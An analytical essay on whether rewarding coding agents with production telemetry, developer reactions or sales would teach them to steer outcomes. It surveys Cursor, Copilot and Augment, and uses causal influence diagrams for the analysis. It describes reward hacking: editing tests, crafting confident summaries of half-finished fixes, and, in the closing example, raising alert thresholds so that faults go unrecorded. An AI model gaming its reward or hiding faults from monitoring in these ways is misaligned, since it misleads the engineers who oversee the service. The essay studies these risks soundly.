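# Does training coding agents on production telemetry and user outcomes teach them to steer outcomes?

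## What are coding agents rewarded for, and what could production data add?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Companies train these agents largely by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Coding scores usually come from automated tests in a simulated environment. Some developers have started to draw scores from real use as well. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its agent partly on how users respond to it. Developers could also score what happens once the code is running, such as errors, outages and sales. An agent could then raise its score by influencing the people and systems behind those results. Whether it would learn to do so depends first on exactly what the training rewards.

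### How reinforcement learning works

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*. At each step, it takes in everything so far (the request, the files it has opened, the output of its last command) and assigns a probability to each possible next action. Training scores the agent's behaviour with a number called the *reward* and adjusts the model to increase it. An *episode* is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward and assigns credit.

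Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes the goal as maximising

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\tau$ for one episode and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward, averaged over the episodes that the current model produces. The weights then move in proportion to

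$$\Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient is the direction of change that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$, and $\Psi_t$ is a score for how good the outcome was. A positive score makes the action more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely.

This rule does not depend on how an action led to the reward. Many current methods also give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an episode the same score, so an irrelevant step in a successful episode is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Training can separate the two only by averaging over many episodes.

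In its plain form, the rule also needs *on-policy* data, meaning episodes produced by the current version of the model. Generating new episodes in a simulation takes only computing time, but with live users the developer has to release each new version to them and see how it behaves, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain point out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

### One episode, from issue to reward

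For example, a coding agent might maintain an online shop's checkout service, which adds up the basket, applies discounts and takes payment. A customer complains of being charged twice. An engineer finds that the service retries the charge when the payment provider is slow to respond. How would this bug become a training task?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the usual way to build a training task. It starts with a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase, that a person wrote to fix a reported issue. Software separates the fix from its tests, restores the repository to its broken state, and packages it with a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. For the checkout service, a test might simulate a slow payment provider and count the charges.

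The agent then attempts the task. In *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a training system from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, every attempt runs in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agent gets the issue and the repository, then searches the files, edits them and runs commands. In one run, an attempt took about 47 turns early in training and 83 late in training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another model trained this way, sets a limit of 200 turns. When the agent finishes, the script tests the final state of the repository and returns 1 or 0, which is the entire reward. In *LEGO-RL*, an attempt lasted about 15 minutes on average, and the median test run took four seconds.

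A single 1 or 0 carries little information, so Du and colleagues have the model attempt each task eight times and compare the results. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r) + \delta}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean over the eight and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. That happened in nearly half the groups. The method still works: on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues, their model went from solving 64.0% to 70.4%.

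Rewards for coding agents rarely depend on tests alone. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, also lists preference signals, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for succinct code and penalties for leaving to-do items unfinished. But Qwen judges that the vast majority of agent training relies on test suites in controlled settings.

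The sandbox limits how the agent can earn its reward. The agent can write good code, tamper with the tests, or look up the published answer. The last two are *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measurable stand-in (a *proxy*) in a way the developer did not intend. The agent cannot reach a shopper from the sandbox, and Cursor filters the sandbox's internet traffic to limit effects on the outside world.

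### Five signals, by distance from the code

Outside the sandbox, "user" can mean either of two groups. Developers direct the agent, read its explanations and can reject its work. End users, here the shop's customers, use the software the agent writes and may not know that an agent exists. Cursor means developers when it writes about learning from users, whereas a reward based on sales would come from the shop's customers.

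| Signal | Who produces it | Usual delay | What the agent could affect on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in a sandbox | A script prepared in advance | Seconds after the attempt | The code; sometimes the tests |
| Reaction in the session | The developer directing the agent | Up to about an hour | What the developer believes about the work |
| Fate of the merged code | Maintainers, and sometimes other agents | Days to months | Where the code sits and how easy it is to change |
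| Production telemetry | The running service, its monitors and on-call engineers | Minutes to hours; longer for incident rates | The service, its neighbours and the monitoring |
| A/B test results | End users | Days to months, often two weeks or less | What end users see and choose |

Developers seldom grade an agent, but their replies can show whether they approve of its work. Qwen collected sessions from senior engineers inside the company and had a second model check each reply for approval or rejection. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied developers mostly go straight to the next request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers' reactions arrive within an hour of the agent suggesting an edit.

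Unlike a test result, the developer's judgement depends partly on what the agent wrote about its own work. A developer might respond better to a confident summary of a half-finished fix to the double charge than to a frank one. Users also sometimes reject work that followed their instructions correctly, so Qwen's second model recorded separately whether each complaint was fair.

After a team merges code into its main codebase, later commits may change or delete it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. With every pull request weighted equally, later commits changed or deleted 34.5% of human-written lines, 24.1% of lines from assistants that a developer supervises, such as GitHub Copilot, and 38.0% of lines from Devin, a more autonomous agent. Among the lines changed or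 deleted, the median time until that happened was about 40 days.

That delay complicates training because any such reward needs an *attribution window*, the period after an action during which events still count toward its reward. A two-week window would miss more than half of those changes. A two-month window would catch more of them, but by then the developer may well have replaced the model that wrote the code, so the data would no longer be on-policy.

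Survival is also a loose proxy for quality. Of the commits that changed agent code, 35.6% fixed bugs and 38.3% improved or extended features, and both are normal for useful code in a busy part of a product. A file's size and recent history predicted changes better than the code itself did. I take this to mean that an agent could raise its survival score by putting code in places nobody works on, or by making it so tangled that people avoid changing it.

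The results also depend on how code survival is measured. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-analysed the same projects in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. When they allowed for lines in one project tending to change together, it did so in only 3. Humans made most of the changes to agent code under every method. A developer who used survival as a reward would have to make the same choices about measurement, and the agent would be trained on a reward that depends on them.

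**Production telemetry** is the data that running software records about itself, such as errors, latency and alerts. Some faults show up only there, because no sandbox reproduces real traffic and data. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov et al., 2026) describes how the company watches for them. A new version goes to a few machines first, and a checking system compares those machines with others still on the old version. If error rates or processor use look worse, most release systems restore the old version automatically. Crashes show up quickly, but other faults emerge only after hours of traffic. A change can also harm a service that another team owns. For example, a new retry rule in the checkout could pass every test and then flood the payment service with requests on a busy Saturday.

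People shape telemetry too, even though it looks more objective than a developer's opinion. At Meta, service owners write many of the checks, set the thresholds, and keep these definitions under version control, much like code. A coding agent with access to those files could change what counts as healthy. Incident counts depend on people even more. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) defines the change fail rate, a common industry measure, as the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production. Somebody has to decide what a failure is and which deployment caused it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which used Microsoft's records, reports that humans rather than automated monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI services and 13.7% in other services.

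**End users in A/B tests.** An A/B test splits users at random between two versions of a product and compares what they do. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) recommends running a test for at least a week, to cover a full weekly cycle. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that tests typically run for three days to three months.

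A code change can quickly affect what users do. Kohavi's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes a new title layout on the search engine Bing that raised revenue by 12%, enough to trigger an alert for a suspected bug within hours. Most changes have much smaller effects, and a checkout change affects only the visitors who reach checkout (10% in Kohavi and Longbotham's illustration), so a small shop would struggle to measure the effect of one patch.

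A short test can also reward the wrong thing. Kohavi and Longbotham warn against using profit as the target, since raising prices can increase profit for a while and reduce it later. Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals between short-run and long-run effects are rare. At Netflix, decisions after two weeks would have matched decisions after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But when Facebook cut notifications down to the relevant ones, time spent on the site fell at first and was higher than in the comparison group a year later. A checkout agent scored on two weeks of revenue could earn its reward by speeding up a slow payment page, or by adding gift wrap to every basket and leaving shoppers to notice and remove it.

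### Steering an outcome

*Outcome-steering* means choosing actions for their predicted effect on a later result in the world, including effects that run through users or infrastructure. An agent that writes careful retry code out of habit may prevent incidents, but it isn't steering outcomes because it doesn't choose the code for its predicted effect. Whether training would produce such habits or outcome-steering is a separate question.

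A *production reward* is a reward computed from telemetry or from what users do, so training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward. An agent can also use production data without being rewarded on it. In one of Cursor's benchmark tasks, for example, the agent gets logs from a live service and has to find a bug, which is ordinary debugging with telemetry as evidence.

Steering is not bad in itself, and good engineers do it routinely. An agent that foresees the Saturday overload steers the incident rate if it limits retries and releases the change to a few machines first, and the shop should want this. Another agent that foresees the same overload also steers the rate if it raises the alert threshold so that nobody opens an incident. If the reward counts only incidents, both agents can earn the same score.

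## Are developers moving toward rewards from production?

Companies that build coding agents have moved partway toward rewards from production. Cursor has trained models several times a day on the reactions of live users, and Augment Code, which makes a competing coding assistant, has trained one on recordings of developers at work. Both kinds of reward are based on what happens in the developer's editor. Neither company's account of this training includes a reward based on incident rates, revenue or A/B tests with the shoppers who use the finished checkout. Cursor's newest models also seem to owe more to simulated environments than to live users, so the movement is not all toward production.

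### Cursor's live training

Cursor started with Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next edit and suggests it. The developer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab is not a coding agent, because it doesn't run commands or carry out tasks from start to finish. It runs every time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it was handling more than 400 million requests a day when Jackson and colleagues described the system.

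Unwanted suggestions distract people, so the reward has to teach the model when to show nothing. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer would accept with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is above 25%. The two numbers set the break-even point. A company that wanted a quieter model could use 0.6 and −0.4, and the model would then do best to stay silent below 40%. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

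GitHub Copilot once handled the same problem with a separate filter. In 2022, the engineer Parth Thakkar found that this filter was a small statistical model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make this judgement. Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab now has some internal estimate of whether the developer will accept a suggestion, though they report no test of this.

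Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved version) of its Tab model and collect the data for the next update. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle covers roughly 25 to 33 million requests. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that developers would have rejected.

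Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, under the name "real-time RL". Composer still gets most of its training in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that, for the live part, Cursor releases a checkpoint and records how developers respond to it in the editor. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then runs automated evaluations to check that the update hasn't made the model unexpectedly worse. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

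Cursor's case for training on live users, even though simulation works well for code, is that a company can copy the computer an agent works on much more easily than it can copy the person giving the instructions. A sandbox can reproduce a checkout service and its failing test, but it can't easily reproduce an engineer who writes one vague sentence about double charges, reads half of the agent's explanation and then changes her mind about what she wants. Researchers are building models that simulate the user, but training with live users avoids any errors those models would introduce.

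In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and developers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are modest, and the post gives neither error margins nor the time an edit had to last to count as persisting. Latency also fell by 10.3%, so some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups could come from speed rather than better code. The test also measured only what developers did, so a retry fix that pleased its developer but flooded the payment service the next Saturday would have counted as a success.

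Cursor had to repair the reward at least twice after Composer learned to exploit it, but it plans to extend the method to longer tasks. It expects agents to work in the background for hours and return to the developer less often. Feedback would then be rarer, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer because the developer would be judging a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. This plan is the most direct evidence that a company wants its rewards to depend on later results, although the rewards would still be based on the developer's judgment rather than on how the software runs.

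### Copilot and Augment

GitHub relies heavily on live data for the Copilot model that completes code as a developer types, but it is less clear whether GitHub trains on that data. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes reinforcement learning with rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness, but does not explain where the scores come from. In GitHub's offline evaluations, a separate language model grades completions on the same three criteria, so the reward may come from a similar grader.

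GitHub A/B tests new models with live developers and releases a model only if the improvements are statistically significant in real work. The tests measure, among other things, how often developers accept a suggestion and how many of the accepted characters they keep. With the latest model, the acceptance rate rose by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%.

GitHub added the retention measure because it found that tuning Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which developers accept easily but may delete a minute later. Cursor made a similar change, from counting accepted suggestions in Tab to measuring whether Composer's edits persist. When an early signal turns out to be a poor proxy, a company can look for a later one that is harder to satisfy without writing useful code. I expect the same reasoning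 to keep moving companies toward signals from production, since even code that survives for months may not do its job.

GitHub's plans are partly evidence against a shift toward rewards from production. An early version of its reinforcement learning favoured long completions padded with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary commentary. It next wants to refine rewards for whether code builds and passes its tests, whether an edit advances what the developer intended, and whether it uses up-to-date libraries. A company can compute the build and test reward without live users.

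Augment's method falls between training in a simulation and training on a live system. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Augment Code, 2024) describes saving repository contents and editor state at regular intervals, along with the sequence of text changes each developer made. Augment used these recordings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how good a code completion is, and then trained the completion model against those predictions. Developers' behaviour therefore shaped the reward, but nobody had to react to each new version of the completion model.

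The reward model could learn from 100 times more data than Augment would have had from valid side-by-side comparisons. Augment said the improvement was equivalent to doubling the model's size or using ten times more fine-tuning data, although the caption on its own chart has double the training data. The company measured the gain on an internal benchmark, which can't show whether developers were better off. The work also predates today's agents and concerns code completion, so it is better evidence that the idea has been around for two years than that Augment trains its current products this way.

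### Newer models rely on built environments

Cursor announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company (Cursor, 2026). By the end of November, the product had been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor developed its newer models jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's artificial intelligence unit.

The first of these, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering how people and agents work with codebases and tools. A model that learns to predict recorded sessions picks up what developers and agents tend to do, whether or not the sessions went well, so including production data in training does not make it a reward. A company could let outcomes influence this training by keeping only the sessions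 that ended well, but Cursor does not say whether that happened here.

The same announcement describes reinforcement learning on difficult problems in realistic environments. Engineers specify a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then build and test the environment. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make. For Grok 4.6, released in August, SpaceXAI credited a longer training run, better engineering data and more reinforcement learning, according to 9to5Mac. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a still longer run, weighted toward problems that take many hours, and mentions no rewards from live users.

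Cursor may have left real-time RL out of its product announcements because they were short. Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, gave more detail in a conference talk. AI Engineer's write-up of the talk, *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), describes two loops. In the outer loop, Cursor gathers complaints, ratings and A/B results that show which checkpoint users prefer, and its staff use them to write new evaluations and harder training tasks. In the inner loop, the model trains on those tasks. For one type of task, agents generate a complex application and then delete a feature, so that some tests fail. The model gets a reward when it rebuilds the feature and all the tests pass.

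Cursor therefore uses user reactions to help decide what to teach, and tests to determine whether an attempt earns a reward. This links user reactions to rewards much more weakly than real-time RL does. If developers complain that the agent asks too few questions, someone at Cursor has to read the complaints and design a task that rewards asking at the right moment. Nothing in the talk rules out that Cursor also runs the live method, but Robinson saw the inner loop as the larger opportunity to speed up progress.

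Cursor is also working on a different weakness of test-based rewards. One score for a whole attempt can't separate the good steps from the bad ones. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added what it calls textual feedback. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. The training system gives a copy of the model a hint listing the available tools, then shifts the original model toward the better choice the copy would make at that point. This makes the feedback more precise without using any new information from production.

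Cognition, which makes the autonomous agent Devin, says it also relies on problems with checkable answers. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a talk by Cognition's research lead. Cognition first trained a model to write faster code for graphics chips, using a public benchmark. It then trained another to find relevant files, scoring its choices against a list of the correct ones. In a single training run, one of its later agents went from solving 52% to 68% of Cognition's internal set of checkable software tasks.

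Other companies may well train their models differently. Jackson and colleagues wrote in their account of Tab that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released a new model every few months. That description came from a competitor, before Composer's live training, and it doesn't establish what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do now.

### Three uses of production data

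A company can use production data to update a model's weights, to choose between finished models, or to give an agent information while it works. These uses create different pressures on the agent. Only the first is training, but "the agent learns from production" often refers to one of the others.

Cursor uses rewards from production to update Tab's weights, and did the same with Composer 1.5. This training can strengthen a way of wording summaries that makes developers complain less, even if nobody at Cursor has noticed the pattern.

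**Choosing between models.** GitHub uses A/B tests to choose between models, and Cursor compares checkpoints for the same purpose. The company uses the results to decide which version to release and, often, which to build on next, but the test itself doesn't change any weights. This is an *outer loop*, a slower selection process around ordinary training. Picking one of eight candidates provides at most three bits of information, whereas a training update can draw on billions of tokens. Selection can still favour any trait that differs between the candidates, including one that nobody meant to select. A company that repeatedly releases the model with the best user retention is rewarding retention in a loose sense, even if the rewards in every training run come only from unit tests.

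**Giving an agent information.** The agent reads telemetry to do its job, but its weights stay the same. Cursor's Rollouts, released in September 2026, works this way. Lalkaka explains in *Bots for the last mile* that Rollouts reads a proposed change before the team merges it and writes a monitoring plan that lists the expected effects and risks. After deployment, it compares the service's telemetry with telemetry from before the change. If something gets worse, it identifies the suspected change and, depending on the settings, alerts the author, pauses the release or prepares a reversal for a person to approve.

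For the shop, Rollouts might detect that payment errors rose in one region after the retry fix and propose undoing the fix. Lalkaka's post doesn't describe any training on the results. But Rollouts links a specific code change to a later effect on a live service, which provides much of what such training would need. If Cursor saved each of the bot's decisions with what happened next, it could use those records to build a production reward.

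Old incidents can also become practice problems. Robinson described an evaluation in which the model gets the logs, chat discussions and documents surrounding a real incident and has to reach the same diagnosis or fix as the engineers. The data comes from production, but the incident is over, so the model can't improve its score by changing the service or influencing the people who run it.

The engineer Boris Tane makes the most ambitious case for software that improves itself using production data. In *Self-improving software is inevitable* (2026), he argues that agents now write most software, but people still relay the evidence of its faults to them by hand. For example, a product manager notices a falling chart and writes a ticket, which an engineer pastes into an agent. Tane calls these people "meat proxies" and wants software to read its own logs, support tickets and revenue, decide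 what to change, release the change and check whether it worked.

Tane compares this to training a neural network. The code corresponds to the weights, the signals from users to the output, and working out what to change to *backpropagation*, which calculates how to adjust a network's weights. The comparison can mislead, because Tane proposes changing the application's code, not the weights of the model that writes it. The agent would get no training reward for raising revenue, but it might be instructed to raise revenue, and the system might keep only the changes that did. The software could then drift toward whatever raises the measured number, even if the model learns nothing from the process.

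Tane also objects to the simpler automations that many teams already run, where an alert triggers an agent to investigate, because they catch only the problems that somebody thought to write an alert for. An agent that reads everything could find the others, but it would also have far more influence over what the company counts as a problem. Tane accepts that engineers, designers and product managers would have to give up deciding what to fix next.

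The table sorts these practices by the five signals.

| Signal | Used to update weights | Used in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in a sandbox | Cursor's and Cognition's agents | GitHub's offline evaluations |
| Reaction in the session | Cursor's Tab and Composer 1.5; Augment's completion model, through a reward model | GitHub's and Cursor's A/B tests; Cursor's choice of new training tasks |
| Fate of merged code | No clear case | GitHub and Cursor measure how much code stays, without stating for how long |
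| Production telemetry | No case in these accounts | Cursor's Rollouts and its evaluations based on past incidents |
| A/B tests on end users | No case in these accounts | Tane's proposal would draw on revenue and user behaviour |

The empty spaces reflect what a handful of companies have chosen to publish, so a company could be training on incidents or sales without disclosing it. An online shop with its own engineers and its own model would have the data and little reason to announce the method.

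### Permission to train on developers' work

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train its models on a developer's codebase, prompts, editor actions and other code data unless the developer turns on Privacy Mode, in which case it does not train on customer data. ConductAtlas, a site that keeps dated copies of companies' terms, recorded the same wording in September 2026.

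The permission clearly covers edits and replies, which are the data real-time RL needs. It does not mention error rates or incident records from a customer's running service. Those might count as "other code data and actions", but a customer who connects a monitoring system to Rollouts may not expect the phrase to include them. A reward based on sales would also use data on purchases by the shop's own customers, who never agreed to Cursor's terms.

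Cursor is meanwhile gaining access to more of the path from editor to production. In August 2026 it launched Origin, a service that hosts customers' code. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had switched Origin on by default for paid plans and published no data terms for it. A company that hosts code can see when later commits change or delete lines its agent wrote. That would make it much easier to build a reward based on what happens to code after it is merged, although Cursor has announced no plan to do so.

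Several incidents in 2026 gave customers reasons to be careful. In July a researcher known as Cereblab tested a SpaceXAI command-line tool, already called Grok Build before Cursor took it over, by telling it to reply "OK" and open no files. The tool uploaded the entire repository anyway, including a history that contained secret keys deleted months earlier, according to CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026). SpaceXAI stopped the uploads, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data already collected but asked users to keep sharing some data for debugging.

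The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor's engineers came across the possible problem in the weeks before August, while developing an assistant for SpaceX. Cursor also admitted that an earlier copy of its own codebase accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on Cursor's benchmark.

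Collecting more data also gives attackers more to steal. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November, an attack on the company began with an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, one of the firms that run models for it. Cursor said the incident involved data it had stored and shared, but that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Collecting telemetry and incident reports would add details about weaknesses in customers' systems to the data attackers could steal.

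### Commercial reasons and practical limits

Companies that sell coding tools have strong reasons to train on what their users do. Their services already produce the data, and hiring experts to label examples is expensive by comparison. Augment estimated that a person might need a whole day to understand a million-line codebase well enough to label one example. Robinson said that the vast majority of Cursor's revenue now comes from agents, so even a small improvement in how people respond to the agents could be worth a lot.

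A company with a strong model of its own also depends less on its suppliers. OpenAI announced in August that it would cut Cursor off from its models, and reversed the decision only in December, after a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Owning a model can also lower prices. At its release, Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios.

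These are reasons to own a good model, but a company can build one without production rewards. The better simulated environments become, the less it gains from live training. Agents can now build many such environments, and Cursor has access to SpaceX's computing power to run them. Simulations are still worst at reproducing users and real traffic. I think companies are more likely to use production rewards there than for ordinary bug fixes, where tests already work.

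Cursor has narrowed the first gap without live rewards. It trains Composer 2 in a close copy of the real product, and it built its benchmark from its own engineers' sessions. The benchmark's requests have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, because real developers leave a lot unsaid. The typical solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two standard public benchmarks. A company can model its tasks on production use while still computing rewards in a sandbox.

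Delay is a serious obstacle to training that depends on later results. Cursor warns that training on data from older versions of the model raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. When later commits changed or deleted lines of code, the median time before they did so was 40 days. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release 192 versions in that time.

Training methods have become more tolerant of old data. Cognition spreads its training across four countries, so some attempts come from a version of the model that is several updates behind. Its early methods barely worked with such attempts, but its later methods can use much older ones. These gaps are still measured in training steps, and a gap of 40 days would be far larger. Faster telemetry, such as crash rates in the first hour, would fit the existing training cycle much better than incident rates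 or long-term sales.

Noise makes the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues found that even developers' immediate reactions are noisy enough to require very large batches. Cursor can fill such batches from its whole user base, whereas one shop's checkout might have a few incidents a month, with many possible causes. Pooling incidents from thousands of companies would give a larger sample, but each company decides what counts as an incident.

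Reinforcement learning also requires trying actions that may turn out badly. A poor suggestion from Tab only distracts a developer for a moment, but a bad change by a checkout agent could charge thousands of people twice before anyone reverses it. The shop could release each change to a small share of traffic first, which would limit the damage but also leave less data to learn from.

Cursor is exploring models tailored to particular organisations, and a single large customer might be the easiest place to try a reward based on telemetry. The customer could consent to the use of its own data and apply one definition of an incident. But it would provide far fewer changes and incidents to train on than Cursor has across all its users.

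## How do incentives change when production signals replace unit tests?

A reward based on a customer's own telemetry would change which things the agent could benefit from influencing. Under unit tests, the agent that maintains the checkout gains nothing by affecting how engineers judge an outage, because their judgement doesn't affect its score. If the reward depends on recorded incidents, the agent could gain by influencing that judgement, since it now affects the reward. Researchers can find such differences before training by diagramming the causal links between an agent's actions and its reward.

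### Control incentives

A *causal influence diagram* has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its reward, and nodes for the other variables that matter. An arrow means one variable directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable could raise the agent's reward.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable only if it can influence that variable and doing so serves its goal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive over attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. The lecturer has no control incentive over illness, which affects attendance but doesn't depend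 on the decision, or over reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which neither depend on the decision nor affect the test.

An agent can therefore have this incentive only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls it an "instrumental control incentive" and proves that this kind of check is sound and complete. Without such a path, the incentive can't exist, whatever numbers are filled into the diagram. Finding a path shows only that some set of numbers would create the incentive, and the actual numbers may not.

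The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that earns the highest possible expected reward, $\mathcal{U}$ the reward, and $X_d$ the value that variable $X$ would take if the agent made some other decision $d$. The agent has a control incentive over $X$ if, for every such policy, there is a situation $\mathbf{pa}_D$ and a decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\right]$$

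The left side uses the agent's real decision everywhere except in its effect on $X$, where it uses the effect of $d$ instead. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one of which affects the world only through $X$. The incentive exists if that copy changes the reward.

The method predicts behaviour only for an agent capable enough to find what raises its reward, and it shows whether an incentive exists without measuring its strength. The basic version also covers only a single decision, whereas a coding agent may take 200 turns. Everitt and colleagues suggest treating a whole policy as one decision, but this hides which step carries the incentive and works only when there is one agent. A single-agent diagram leaves out how engineers adapt to a coding agent, for example by trusting its summaries less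 after a bad week.

### From the sandbox to the shop

When test results are the reward, the agent influences its reward mainly by changing the repository being tested. If it can edit the tests, it can also change those. If it has internet access, it can copy the published fix into its patch. This requires reading outside the sandbox, but the agent gains nothing by changing the website that holds the fix.

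The agent also writes a summary for the developer. In the sandbox, the summary doesn't affect the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control what any developer believes.

Now suppose the reward is minus one for every incident that the shop records. The agent changes the deployed code, which changes how the service behaves. The service may then set off alerts, and an on-call engineer decides whether to record an incident. The agent can affect nearly every step. It might edit the alert settings, and its description of the change might influence the engineer's decision. Its code can also change how much load the checkout puts on the payment service, which can determine which team has an incident to record. If the reward were sales instead, the agent would affect it mainly through what shoppers see and choose.

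| Variable | Reward from sandbox tests | Reward from recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout code | On a path | On a path |
| Test files | On a path if the agent can edit them | On a path if they decide what the shop deploys |
| Developer's opinion of the change | No path | On a path if the developer approves deployment |
| Alert thresholds | No path | On a path |
| On-call engineer's judgement | No path | On a path |
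| Payment service | No path | On a path if its failures count against the checkout |
| Shoppers' complaints | No path | On a path if a complaint can open an incident |

Cursor's live training already fits a diagram of this wider kind, although the diagram's paths end with the developer's reaction. Jackson and colleagues warn that the model can learn to exploit any step between collecting the data and computing the reward.

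Some of the new paths are the reason to use production rewards, because the shop wants the agent to influence how the service behaves. Others run through what *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls *delicate* state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The on-call engineer's judgement fits this description. Nobody can say in advance how many incidents she should declare, so the shop can't simply reward the right number. Alert thresholds are delicate for another reason the paper gives, which is that when an agent can change the equipment that computes its reward, the changed equipment may no longer penalise it for the change.

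A missing path offers only limited protection. If failures in the payment service don't count against the checkout, the agent gains nothing by causing or avoiding them, so a careless retry rule could still flood the service as a side effect.

### A repair and a raised threshold

The incident reward could favor hiding faults over fixing them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the double-charging bug will cause five serious faults next month if nobody touches it. The agent can repair the retry code, which cuts the expected number to one. It can also raise the alert threshold until no fault triggers an alert, so nobody would record an incident even though the five expected faults would still occur. The shop's old test suite, which checks totals and discounts, passes in every case.

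| Change | Expected faults | Recorded incidents | Incident reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Repair the code | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Raise the threshold | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the threshold scores one point more than making the repair, although it leaves the shop with five times as many faults. Doing both scores no higher than raising the threshold alone.

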